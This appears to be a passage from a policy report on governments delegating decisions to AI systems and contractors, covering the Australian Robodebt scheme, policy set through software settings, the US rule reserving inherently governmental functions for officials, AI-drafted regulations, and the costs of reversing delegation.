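The system compared the income employers reported to the tax office with the income people declared to the benefits agency. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, it spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer gave, often a whole year. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six. Spread over 26 fortnights, her income becomes A$500 a fortnight, so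 it looks as if she earned money while she was on benefits and must repay some of them.

The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Before Robodebt, compliance officers checked about 20,000 files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. After its full launch in September 2016, the system sent 20,000 notices a week. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaged income.

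The debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated. As UTS (2023) points out, people could not tell whether a debt was wrong, so they could hardly challenge it. Staff had left the compliance team's phone number off the first letters to make people respond online. Some people who had moved house never received a letter and first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

Terry Carney, in a chapter of Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023), writes that tribunals outside the department corrected only 0.05 percent of robodebts. A successful appeal cancelled one person's debt but left the formula in place. The department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and newspapers were widely reporting mistaken debts by January 2017. The government continued until November 2019, according to the summary of the report by the Royal Commission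 into the Robodebt Scheme.

Few people were blamed, and only years later. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the scheme. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either official to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

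It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had initiated the scheme and later became prime minister. Brown reports in *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* that it attributed his failure to notice misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison welcomed the finding that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair*. This is the principal's problem again, though without a contractor, because the minister depended on reports from the people whose work he was supposed to control.

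Compensation has taken even longer. The government paid A$112 million in 2022 and refunded or cancelled the debts. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered, for an average of A$3,800 each. Some payments are due by March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The claimants could win the new settlement only after the Royal Commission revealed that officials had tried to mislead investigations, which the first settlement did not take into account.

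Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than modern AI. Outside firms collected some of the debts, and the consultancy PwC helped with operational problems, but the government designed the scheme and answered for the decisions. The government did not need a supplier's permission to stop the scheme, and it had legal advice that something was wrong. An agency with a shorter chain of suppliers therefore has fewer excuses for not correcting a fault, but it still has to be willing to correct it.

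An AI system could make a scandal like Robodebt harder to resolve through a class action. Robodebt applied the same unlawful formula to everyone, so a single class action could cover hundreds of thousands of people. If an AI system weighs each file differently, claimants may struggle to show that they were all harmed by the same fault.

### How settings become policy

Robodebt also changed, without a vote in Parliament, who owed the government money. An early briefing told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging, and it falsely said that how income was assessed would not change. The government then made the change through a formula in the software when it should have amended the law.

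The same can happen when an agency buys an AI system. Suppose the disability system has a setting for how many days it waits for a missing hospital record before refusing a claim. If an American agency put this limit in a binding regulation, it would normally have to publish a draft, invite comments and explain its final choice, and claimants could challenge the regulation in court. None of this happens if an integrator's employee sets the limit by typing "0" into a settings page. The purchase contract may already have ruled out waiting by requiring a decision within one day.

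Goodwin and Salem add that making policy through procurement gives political appointees more influence inside the government. Appointees can easily dominate a purchase, but they depend heavily on career civil servants to write a regulation.

Agencies made policy without public comment long before they bought AI. US law lets them issue interpretations and general policy statements this way, and officials follow internal manuals for much of their work. A setting in an AI system can be harder to challenge than a manual because it may exist only in a supplier's software. Sometimes nobody has written the policy down. For example, a system trained on old decisions may learn to refuse claims from people who went a certain time without treatment, although no official chose that limit.

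Goodwin and Salem suggest that Congress set conditions on AI purchases, much as the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act restricted what the government could buy from certain Chinese companies. Agencies had to write regulations to carry out that restriction. Writing similar regulations for AI would let the public comment on general contract conditions, but probably not on details such as how long one system waits for a hospital record. To allow comment on those details, an agency would have to publish the settings that can change a claimant's result and invite comments before altering them.

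### How people react to losing control

Wuttke and colleagues tested whether people feel they lose control when their government delegates work to AI. They used principal-agent theory to identify three tensions:

- Assessability is whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions.
- Dependency is whether the government can still take the work back.
- Contestability is whether people can challenge a decision.

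Wuttke and colleagues expect what they call "failure by success", in which AI makes services more efficient at first, so governments use more of it, but its problems later become visible and damage public support.

They registered their main predictions in advance and tested part of this in a survey experiment with 1,198 people in the UK. Each participant read three short descriptions, about taxes, welfare benefits and assessing the risk of releasing defendants on bail. For each one, they were randomly shown a version in which human officials did the work, AI did routine tasks with good results, or AI brought the same benefits but also one of the three problems. Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its decisions.

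| Description | Perceived loss of control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | about 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to understand | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to reverse | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to challenge | 5.36 |

Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, a standardised effect of 0.36, but it also made people feel less in control, with an effect of 0.25. Descriptions that mentioned a problem reduced people's sense of control much more, with effects between 0.84 and 0.89, and lowered trust below its level with human officials. Between 66 and 71 percent of the people who read them wanted the government to use less AI.

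The results were similar for taxes, welfare and bail, so they do not depend on one sensitive use. In a pre-test with 301 people, the descriptions changed beliefs as intended. For example, people who read that AI decisions were hard to challenge were less likely to think they could effectively contest unfair treatment by the state.

The experiment measured people's attitudes, not how much control they actually had. A government could make its AI decisions easy to appeal and still leave people feeling powerless, or it could hide the problems and keep their trust. Participants were told about each problem directly, whereas real problems might take years to become known. The experiment also did not describe human officials or contractors who were equally hard to challenge, so some of the large effects may come from the problems themselves rather than from AI. A hollow state without any AI might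 provoke the same reaction.

### Fewer failures or quieter ones

People can react only to failures they learn about, and Niu argues that capable governments may hide failures without intending to. He compares AI systems to the chancellors and secretaries of imperial China, who controlled which documents reached the emperor and drafted his replies. The emperor kept the right to decide but had no independent way to check what he was told. Similarly, an efficient digital administration may absorb complaints and smooth over errors before any politician or journalist hears of them.

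Niu tested one implication with data from ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. He measured digital capacity with a United Nations index of online public services, and visible failures with the AI Incident Database, which draws on media reports and other public sources. He compared each country with itself over time. When a country's index was 0.1 higher, on a 0-to-1 scale, the database was about 10 percentage points less likely to contain any AI incident from that country the following year. The index had no clear relation to the number of incidents per person.

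The evidence is thin. The main estimate rests on 80 observations, and its standard error is half as large as the estimate. A second statistical method gave a clearer result but could use only six of the countries. The database also covers failures by private companies, and it is not obvious how a better government website would reduce the number of reported self-driving car crashes.

The simplest rival explanation is that capable governments make fewer mistakes. Niu accepts that his data cannot rule this out, because governments that prevent failures and governments that conceal them both have clean records. He leans towards concealment, partly because Australia and the Netherlands score highly on digital government and both had serious scandals. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated characteristics such as dual nationality as signs of possible childcare benefit fraud, and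 officials then found it almost impossible in practice to clear the families it flagged.

Robodebt does not fit this account well. According to the Royal Commission, newspapers and social media were "saturated" with stories of mistaken debts within about four months of the full launch. The government knew about the failure but defended the scheme. Publicity was therefore not enough to correct the failure, although it might have come sooner if the notices had explained the debts.

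An agency could check whether fewer complaints mean fewer errors by having experienced officials redo a random sample of decisions every year. If digital agencies made fewer errors in these samples, they would be safer. If they made just as many errors but attracted fewer complaints, Niu would be right to worry.

### Making suppliers answer in court

The US Constitution restrains governments, not private companies. A claimant can argue that an agency denied her a fair procedure, but she cannot normally make the same argument against the firm that built its software. Crawford and Schultz, in *AI Systems as State Actors*, see this as a gap because state governments have defended themselves in court by saying they did not understand the systems they had bought. Nobody is then accountable for a decision that the agency cannot explain and the supplier does not have to explain.

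Crawford and Schultz argue that developers whose systems directly influence government decisions should be treated as state actors, private parties that must respect constitutional rights because of their role in government. Courts already treat some companies this way in limited circumstances. They ask whether the company performs a traditional government function, whether the government compelled it to act, and whether the two acted jointly.

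In West v. Atkins (1988), the Supreme Court treated a private doctor as a state actor because he cared for prisoners under a contract with the state. But in Blum v. Yaretsky (1982), it did not treat private nursing homes as state actors when they moved Medicaid patients to cheaper care, although the state regulated the homes and paid the patients' bills. Courts could decide either way on whether an AI supplier is a state actor.

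Even if courts accepted the argument, it would help only some claimants. An agency that refuses a claim by mistake but offers a proper appeal may have respected the claimant's constitutional rights. Claimants in federal programmes face another obstacle, because in Correctional Services Corporation v. Malesko (2001) the Supreme Court did not let a federal prisoner seek damages for a constitutional violation from the company that ran his halfway house. The proposal would probably do more for people in state-run programmes such as Medicaid.

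It would also matter which supplier a court held liable. The integrator that wrote the instructions for disability claims is much more closely connected to the refusal than the developer of a general model, who may not know that the agency uses it. If courts held every firm in the chain liable, some might stop selling to benefits agencies or charge more to cover the risk. Holding only the integrator liable might leave claimants suing a small company that could not pay.

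Without waiting for the courts, an agency can write a contract that requires the supplier to explain disputed decisions, give evidence in appeals, and pay for a review of other claims if a fault is found. The contract would not give claimants a right to sue, but it would make it easier for them to learn the reasons for a decision and get errors corrected.

### What good records could add

Decisions made by AI could also be easier to check than decisions made by officials. An official who refused a claim three years ago may have left only a short note and may no longer remember why. An agency that keeps a full log of an AI system's work can run an old claim again.

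In the case of the missing hospital record, the agency could add the record and see whether the system now grants the claim. If it does, the agency has good evidence that the missing record caused the refusal. The agency should repeat the test, because AI models often give somewhat different answers to the same question. If the system refuses the original claim in 60 of 100 attempts, the claimant's result was partly luck. This would be very hard to establish about a human official's decision.

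Schmitz and Bryson share this optimism, but warn that a digital system won't necessarily create the records needed or prevent people from altering them. They argue that gaps in accountability result from choices about how to design the system and the organisation around it, and are not an inevitable result of using AI. The belief that AI is always opaque could make matters worse, because an agency that expects no explanation may buy a system that cannot provide one.

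To repeat a decision, an agency needs the original documents, instructions and settings, and the same version of the model. A supplier that updates its model may withdraw the old version, so the contract would have to require the supplier to keep it available until the deadline for appeals has passed. Niu adds that a record should include what the system left out. For a welfare claim, the record would list the information the system used, what it found but excluded, and what it cut for length, with a standard reason for each. Auditors could then look for patterns across many claims without access to the model's internal workings.

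His list would miss the hospital record because the system never retrieved it, so the log should also compare each file with the documents a complete claim normally contains.

Claimants also need to see how a decision was made, in a form they can use. Carney describes the older software that calculated Australian welfare debts as producing print-outs full of acronyms, which even tribunals had to decipher. He contrasts Robodebt with a Swedish student benefits programme, whose officials explained their calculations and gave people an immediate chance to correct mistakes. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission recommended plain-language explanations for the people affected and wanted independent experts to be able to examine the rules and algorithms. Experts could not do so if a supplier kept its system secret.

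People can also trust a computer record too much, as they did in the British Post Office's Horizon scandal (see the section on reversing delegation). A log does not alert anyone to a problem the way an uneasy official might, so someone outside the team that runs the system has to be able to read it.

Good records let a government correct a fault for everyone affected, once it decides to do so. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations found that the welfare penalty system Deloitte had reviewed did not always follow the law and had wrongly stopped some people's payments. The department paused some of its penalty powers and, according to its page *Assuring integrity targeted compliance framework*, is using its own data to identify the people most likely to have lost money and invite them to claim compensation. Two of the powers resumed on 26 October 2026. The Robodebt records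 likewise allowed the government to find the debts that relied on averaged income and reduce them to zero, but it did not decide to do so until 2020.

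## Which functions the law reserves for officials

Appeals and compensation help people after a decision has gone wrong. The law can also act earlier by reserving some kinds of work for officials. In the United States, federal employees must perform every "inherently governmental function", and agencies may not contract it out. Because this rule divides work between officials and contractors, it is unclear how it applies when an official hands the work to an AI system.

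### The definition and its two tests

Congress defined "inherently governmental functions" in the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 to contrast them with commercial work. The Act's main purpose was to make agencies list the commercial work they did themselves that firms might do instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*.

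The Act defines a function as inherently governmental if it is "so intimately related to the public interest as to require performance by" federal employees. This is almost circular, but the Act adds that the definition covers work requiring discretion in applying federal authority, or value judgements in making decisions for the government, including judgements about "monetary transactions and entitlements". Examples include binding the United States by regulation and significantly affecting someone's life, liberty or property. The definition excludes gathering information, giving advice, and routine internal work such as running a cafeteria.

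The main guidance on applying this definition is the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). It provides two tests, and a function that meets either of them is inherently governmental:

- The nature of the function: the work exercises the sovereign powers of the United States, as when someone makes an arrest, sentences a criminal to prison or represents the country at an intergovernmental body. The amount of discretion involved does not matter.
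- The exercise of discretion: the work involves choosing between two or more courses of action, and the choice commits the government. A contractor may still make such choices if existing policies set a range of acceptable decisions and officials oversee them meaningfully, with final approval where necessary.

An agency may let a contractor sell surplus government property at prices within a set range, but an official has to decide which property to sell.

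Two further categories cover work that contractors may do under certain conditions. "Closely associated" functions are close to being inherently governmental, such as analysing policy options or giving officials legal advice. An agency must consider using its own employees for these functions, and if it hires a contractor, it must supervise the work more closely. "Critical" functions are those an agency needs in order to perform and control its mission, so they vary by agency. One example in the letter is mediation at the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service.

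The boundaries can be odd. Under specific policy direction, a contractor may draft a regulation that binds a whole industry, because that work is only closely associated with inherently governmental functions. Drafting an agency's reply to a letter from Congress is inherently governmental, so a contractor may not do it.

### Finished drafts and the duty to keep capability

A contractor hired to advise can end up making the decision. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy therefore ruled out contractor work "so close to a final agency product" that it effectively preempts the officials' decision. To prevent this, an agency needs enough trained staff to evaluate the work independently, and it should consider whether those staff will have time to do so. In comments published with the letter, the office added that approval cannot be a "rubber stamp" by a government that depends completely on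 the contractor's superior knowledge.

Whether a draft breaks this rule depends on the agency as well as the draft. The same polished draft regulation might be acceptable in a department whose lawyers could have written it, but not in one whose lawyers have left.

For critical functions, an agency must keep "sufficient internal capability". It needs employees who can understand its requirements, come up with alternatives and manage the work. If a contractor defaults, the agency must be able to continue critical operations with its own staff, another contractor or both.

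Letting agencies use another contractor weakens this requirement, because an agency whose staff could no longer do the work might comply by having a second firm ready. With AI, both firms might build their products on the same model, so a fault in the model could stop both. The letter separately tells agencies to give their employees enough work to build skills and retain institutional knowledge. Having recruits decide some disability claims themselves would serve that purpose.

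### What survived the procurement overhaul

In 2025 the Trump administration began rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The rewrite cannot change the FAIR Act, which only Congress can amend. Policy Letter 11-01 also appears to remain in effect, since the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Agencies* (January 2026) treats the letter's definition as current.

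Part 7 of *FAR Overhaul*, the interim text of the new rulebook, keeps the ban, stating that "contracts must not be used to perform inherently governmental functions". Before an agency invites bids, a responsible official must confirm in writing that the work includes no such functions. Part 37 requires agencies to assign enough qualified employees to oversee contractors who support government decisions, and to make sure that documents written by contractors are marked as such or disclose the contractor's involvement.

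The policy letter's list of reserved functions includes determining "the content and application of regulations", but the list in Part 7 now mentions only their application. Contractors probably still may not decide what a regulation requires, since the list is not exhaustive and the FAIR Act covers binding the government by regulation, but the omission removes the plainest statement of that rule. Neither Part 7 nor Part 37 mentions critical functions, so for most agencies the duty to keep internal capability seems to rest on the policy letter.

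Nearly all agencies have adopted the interim text, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). In June 2026 the government proposed permanent rules that would move the ban from Part 7 to Part 37, and Wiley wrote that lawyers widely expected the final rules to take effect that year. Under the proposal, sections that no statute requires would also expire unless the government renewed them. Wiley gives the time limit as five years, while Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* gives it as four. The FAIR Act's definition would not expire, but some of the procedures for applying it might.

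The definition now also helps decide which work should leave government. An April 2025 Pentagon memo, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, stated that functions that are not inherently governmental "should be prioritized for privatization".

### Why an AI tool can fall outside the rule

If a company's staff read disability files and chose which claims to refuse, the company would be performing an inherently governmental function, unless Congress had authorised it to do so. If an AI system read the same files and proposed the same refusals, and an official confirmed them, a federal employee would, on paper, have made every decision. Because the AI system is neither an employee nor a contractor, work that the company could not lawfully do might pass as the official's own.

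The size of this gap depends on how the agency gets the system. Part 7 applies to "all contracts for services", and the official who certifies a contract must consider how far the contractor's services or work products would restrict officials' discretion. An agency that pays an integrator to run an AI agent for claims has bought something close to a service, and it could reasonably treat the agent's decisions as the contractor's.

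A chatbot licence is harder to classify. Under Part 37, a service contract "directly engages the time and effort of a contractor" to perform a task rather than supply a product, but the supplier's employees spend no time on any particular claim. The permanent rules would define a service contract more simply, as one whose main purpose is to obtain services, but that would not settle the question either. If an agency downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, it may have no contract with the developer for the rule to restrict.

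### The argument for extending the rule

The case for applying the rule to AI has four premises:

1. The rule exists so that the government acts on "informed, independent judgments" by officials, which is the policy stated in the 2011 letter.
2. A nearly finished product can displace an official's judgement even if she keeps the power to reject it. The letter already accepts this for contractors' work.
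3. AI output can displace it too, if she lacks the time or knowledge to evaluate the output.
4. The effect on her judgement is the same whether a person or a machine produced the draft.

If all four are true, the limits on contractors' products should apply to AI output as well.

The experiments on human review described earlier support the third premise. The first premise is true but incomplete, because the rule also guards against divided loyalty. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy warned that contractors may have motives other than the public interest, and that an agency may be unable to control them as it does its own employees. This concern applies to an AI supplier, but less to a model the agency runs itself.

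The fourth premise is the most contested, because software has helped officials decide for decades. A computer that calculates a pension produces a final figure, which officials rarely recalculate. If relying on a nearly final product were enough to break the rule, using the pension computer would break it too, but nobody thinks the law requires federal employees to do the arithmetic themselves.

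This reply shows that the rule should not cover all software, but it does not justify exempting AI. The pension computer already passes the discretion test because Congress and the agency have chosen the formula, and the computer applies it to facts that have one correct answer. A system that decides whether a woman with back pain can work chooses between alternatives that the rules leave open. The same test would catch some very simple software. Robodebt used only arithmetic, but spreading a person's income evenly over the year was a policy choice. The limit should therefore depend on who makes the choice and not on how advanced the software is.

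Another reply is that the official remains responsible and can override the system. Under the policy letter, the power to override a contractor's discretionary decisions is necessary but not sufficient. Officials are also expected to be able to judge the work independently, which a busy reviewer may be unable to do.

### Applying the tests to three cases

The table shows how the two tests would apply if a contractor did the work. Extending the rule to AI systems would place the same limits on them.

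| Task | Nature of the function | Exercise of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a regulation | Issuing a regulation is a sovereign act, but drafting one is not | Depends on whether officials settled the policy first |
| Approving a benefit automatically | Unclear | Little if the criteria are fixed, but a lot if they require medical judgement |
| Refusing a benefit automatically | Unclear, though it may affect someone's property | The same, plus the choice of whether to seek more evidence |

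The nature test is little help in deciding which work in a benefits office the law reserves for officials. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy itself accepted that the test's value "may be limited", and its examples of arrest, prison and diplomacy have little in common with benefits work.

#### Regulations drafted by AI

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. ProPublica relied on department records and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to one person who attended. He asked the audience for a topic and typed in keywords, and Gemini produced a document that resembled a proposed rule. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself.

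The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. "We don't even need a very good rule," he added. "We want good enough."

A contractor who wrote a proposed rule from a few keywords would probably go beyond the closely associated category. The policy letter lets contractors support the development of regulations under "specific policy direction", and a few keywords only identify a topic. They don't settle, for example, which trucks a braking rule covers or how long their owners have to comply. If officials make those choices first, Gemini is only used to put them into words. Otherwise, the first draft will contain choices that no official made, and the official reviewing it has to notice each one in order to reconsider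 it.

The department may also be short of people who would notice mistakes in AI drafts. One employee thought that staff would end up proofreading what the machine wrote. ProPublica reported a net loss of nearly 4,000 of the department's 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. Still, the department may review drafts of real rules more carefully than a demonstration. An employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time.

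One employee recalled that the presenter dismissed most of what goes into the preambles of these documents as "word salad". But an agency explains its reasons in the preamble, and since SEC v. Chenery (1943) US courts have judged an agency's action on the reasons the agency gave. If a model writes the reasons after officials have chosen a policy, a court may review reasons that had no influence on the decision. Agency lawyers can also write justifications after the fact, but they can at least ask the officials what their reasons were.

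By September the use of AI in rulemaking was "no longer hypothetical", according to the law professor Bridget Dooling. Her abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), notes that people can contest a rule in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, but can object to the use of AI only if they know the agency used it. Agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules, and readers may not be able to tell. Courts also presume that officials have done their work properly.

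The marking rule in Part 37 would help with a contractor's draft, but it does not require employees to mark drafts they write with AI. Former federal officials nevertheless warn that courts could overturn rules written with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a concern that agencies may also find such rules harder to explain and defend.

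#### Automatic approvals

The FAIR Act's definition of an inherently governmental function includes judgements about entitlements and control over federal spending. A contractor therefore could not simply decide who receives a disability benefit. The definition makes no exception for automatic approvals, which look harmless because the claimant gets what she asked for.

Fixed criteria make automation easier to defend. If a benefit depends only on age and years of contributions, each claim has one lawful answer, and automation delegates no discretion. For a disability benefit, an agency could set a narrow range in advance, such as claims in which a hospital has confirmed one of a list of severe conditions. Officials would then need to check a random sample of the approvals, because people rarely appeal against receiving money. An agency that finds its mistakes years later may demand repayment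 from people who have already spent the money.

#### Automatic refusals

Refusals involve the same kind of judgement but do more harm when they are wrong. When a hospital record is missing, the system can request it or refuse the claim. A contractor could not make that choice without limits set in advance and meaningful oversight. An official with five minutes to confirm each refusal might not provide that oversight.

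An agency could therefore let the system approve claims but send every possible refusal to an official. This is a sensible division of work, but it changes the mix of claims the official sees. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 claims deserve approval, and the system correctly approves 400 of them. The official receives the other 600 claims, of which only 200 deserve approval. She used to approve most claims and now has to refuse two-thirds of those she receives. She may start to treat the fact that a claim was sent to her as a recommendation to refuse it. Mixing in some claims the system would have approved, without telling her which they are, would reduce that risk.

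Congress can authorise exceptions to the general rule. Private contractors decide most ordinary Medicare claims, and state employees make most initial decisions on Social Security disability claims. Congress could authorise automatic decisions in the same way, which would at least make the choice public.

### Other legal limits on automated decisions

The White House memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers AI whether an employee or a contractor operates it. (A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying AI.) For high-impact uses, an agency has to test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide suitable human oversight. People the system harms should have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. These requirements close part of the gap, but they do not reserve any decision for an official, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive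 them. An agency can also avoid them by concluding that the AI output is not the "principal basis" for a decision.

In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), an Australian court considered whether a computer-generated letter was a decision. A taxpayer had received a letter that appeared to cancel the interest on his debt if he paid about A$839,000 by a certain date. He paid on time, but the tax office then said it had not agreed to cancel the interest. An official had generated the letter by entering information into a template system, and had not checked it. Two of the three judges held that there was no decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The third judge disagreed, arguing that the law has to recognise decisions made without human thought.

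The majority's approach protects agencies from their computers' mistakes at the expense of people who rely on official letters. It might also leave a claimant with no decision to appeal if a machine refused her claim. Australian social security law avoids this problem by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's. The claimant can then appeal, but the law no longer requires anyone to have considered her claim.

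The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an AI system's recommendation to refuse a benefit could count as a decision if officials nearly always follow it. This resembles the American rule about products that preempt an official's judgement, but it applies to software and a claimant can enforce it. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone that requirement.

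The United Kingdom has loosened its version of the EU right. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so having someone sign it is not enough to avoid the rules. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive information such as health records, which a disability claim would normally include. But these limits may not stop a benefits office from automating such decisions, because the Social Security Act 1998 already lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it.

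US law outside procurement may also permit a good deal of automation. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr made this case in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), a law review article about federal agencies using machine learning. The constitutional limits on delegating government power are strictest when the power goes to private parties who might use it for their own benefit. Coglianese and Lehr argued that officials can keep control of an algorithm because it has no interests of its own and its designers have to specify its goal in mathematical terms.

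Coglianese and Lehr also considered the right to a fair procedure. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the cost of extra safeguards. An algorithm could do well under that approach if it made fewer mistakes than officials.

Both arguments are strong for a system that makes one well-defined prediction, the kind of machine learning Coglianese and Lehr had in mind. They are weaker for a language model that drafts a regulation, because the agency has not specified any mathematical goal for it. Courts applying Mathews also look at how a procedure works in most cases, but a disability system could have a low overall error rate and still wrongly refuse most people whose hospital records are missing. Even where Coglianese and Lehr are right, they show only that the Constitution permits automation.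 Congress or the White House could still reserve more work for officials than the Constitution requires.

### How well the rule restrained contracting

The rule seems to have been only a weak restraint on contracting, which matters if it is to be extended to AI. Nobody knows how much more work agencies would have contracted out without it, but President Obama wrote in 2009 that the line between reserved and commercial work had become blurred and that contractors may have been doing inherently governmental work. He ordered the review that produced the policy letter.

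The letter still allows contractors to do most of the work that leads up to a decision. When an agency buys a new computer system, for example, one contractor may research the market, draft the statement of work, evaluate the bids and draft the memo that justifies the price. Another may later collect evidence on how well the supplier performed and recommend a rating. Officials have to approve the main documents, judge whether the price is fair and award the contract. Officials who understand the work are in control, but the file can contain all the same signatures even if they don't understand it.

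Enforcement is weak too. The letter creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. According to the earlier Congressional Research Service report, an agency might still be able to contract out a function that a judge had declared inherently governmental under a constitutional test. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2026 that the lists of commercial work required by the FAIR Act are often old and irregular. Dooling argues that using contractors to write regulations was already weakening the assumption that agencies control their own rules before AI undermined it completely.

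The rule has had some value because it keeps a named official responsible for the final decision. Congress has also used the category to protect particular jobs, such as instructors at the Federal Law Enforcement Training Center. About 30,000 people signed a form letter asking the government to extend the category to closely associated and critical functions. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy refused because the extension would have stopped agencies from using contractors' expertise.

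The office also rejected a "principal-agent" test proposed by some commenters. It would have reserved a function for employees if letting outsiders perform it created serious risks because the government could not control them well enough. The office thought the test would identify few additional functions and cause confusion. That may have been right for contractors, but the test would suit AI better than the two the office adopted, because it depends on how much control the government has rather than whom it employs.

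An agency writing a regulation could make that control visible by having an official set out the main policy choices, the alternatives and the reasons in a short memo before anyone asks a model for a draft. The agency would publish the memo with the proposed rule and disclose which parts AI had drafted, as it already must for a contractor's work. The official could still ask a chatbot to write the memo, but when the public comments arrived, she would find it harder to defend choices she had not made.

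## Why delegation is hard to reverse

A legal limit on delegation does little good if the agency can no longer do the work any other way. Suppose a benefits agency decides that its AI system refuses too many disability claims. The agency could change supplier, run a model on its own computers, or return the claims to officials. If every option costs too much, the agency is locked in, and its supplier has little reason to believe a threat to leave.

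Almost all of the evidence is about switching suppliers. Much less is known about returning work to people after an AI system has done it for years.

### What the agency would have to replace

| Cost | Changing supplier | Running a model itself | Returning work to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Getting files, logs and test cases out of the old supplier's format | The same, plus storing them securely | Putting files in a form that officials can work from |
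| Integration | Connecting the new system to records and payments | The same, plus computers to run the model | Restoring the forms and screens that officials used |
| Retraining | Teaching reviewers how the new system behaves | Teaching technical staff to maintain it | Teaching officials to decide claims |
| Lost staff | Few, if the reviewers have stayed | Engineers, whom the agency may never have had | Most of the officials who used to decide claims |
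| Lost reasons | Why the old supplier chose its settings | The same | Why earlier officials read the rules as they did |

When the reasons for a system's settings are lost, the loss is easy to overlook. Suppose the old system waits 21 days for records from one hospital and seven days for records from the others. Someone chose the longer wait because that hospital is slow, but never wrote down the reason. A new supplier might set every wait to seven days, and that hospital's patients would start losing their claims.

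These costs affect the price even if the agency never leaves. Suppose a rival offers the same service for $1 million a year, and moving to it would cost $1.5 million. Over a three-year contract, the agency would do better to stay as long as its present supplier charged less than $1.5 million a year. The most that supplier can charge is:

rival's yearly price + (switching cost ÷ years in the contract)

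If the agency could move for $300,000, the limit would fall to $1.1 million. The lower moving cost would save the agency up to $400,000 a year, even if it stayed. The formula assumes that the two services are equally good and that the supplier knows what a move would cost. A supplier that has built the connections to the agency's other systems can probably estimate that cost well.

### How often cities take work back

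Lock-in is far from universal in ordinary contracting. Warner and Hefetz (2012), in *Insourcing and outsourcing*, found that between 2002 and 2007 US local governments took services back about as often as they contracted out new ones. Earlier surveys by the International City/County Management Association, which also supplied the data for that study, give these shares of all services:

| What happened to the service | 1992–1997 | 1997–2002 |
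|---|---|---|
| Government staff provided it throughout | 44% | 44% |
| Contractors provided it throughout | about 27% | about 27% |
| The city contracted it out | 18% | 12% |
| The city took it back | 11% | 18% |

In 1997, contractors were providing about 45 percent of services. Within five years, cities had taken back 18 percent of services, about two-fifths of what they had contracted out, and left the other 27 percent with contractors. No national survey asked about reversals directly, so researchers inferred them by comparing a city's answers at the start and end of each period. They would have missed any service that a city took back and contracted out again within a period.

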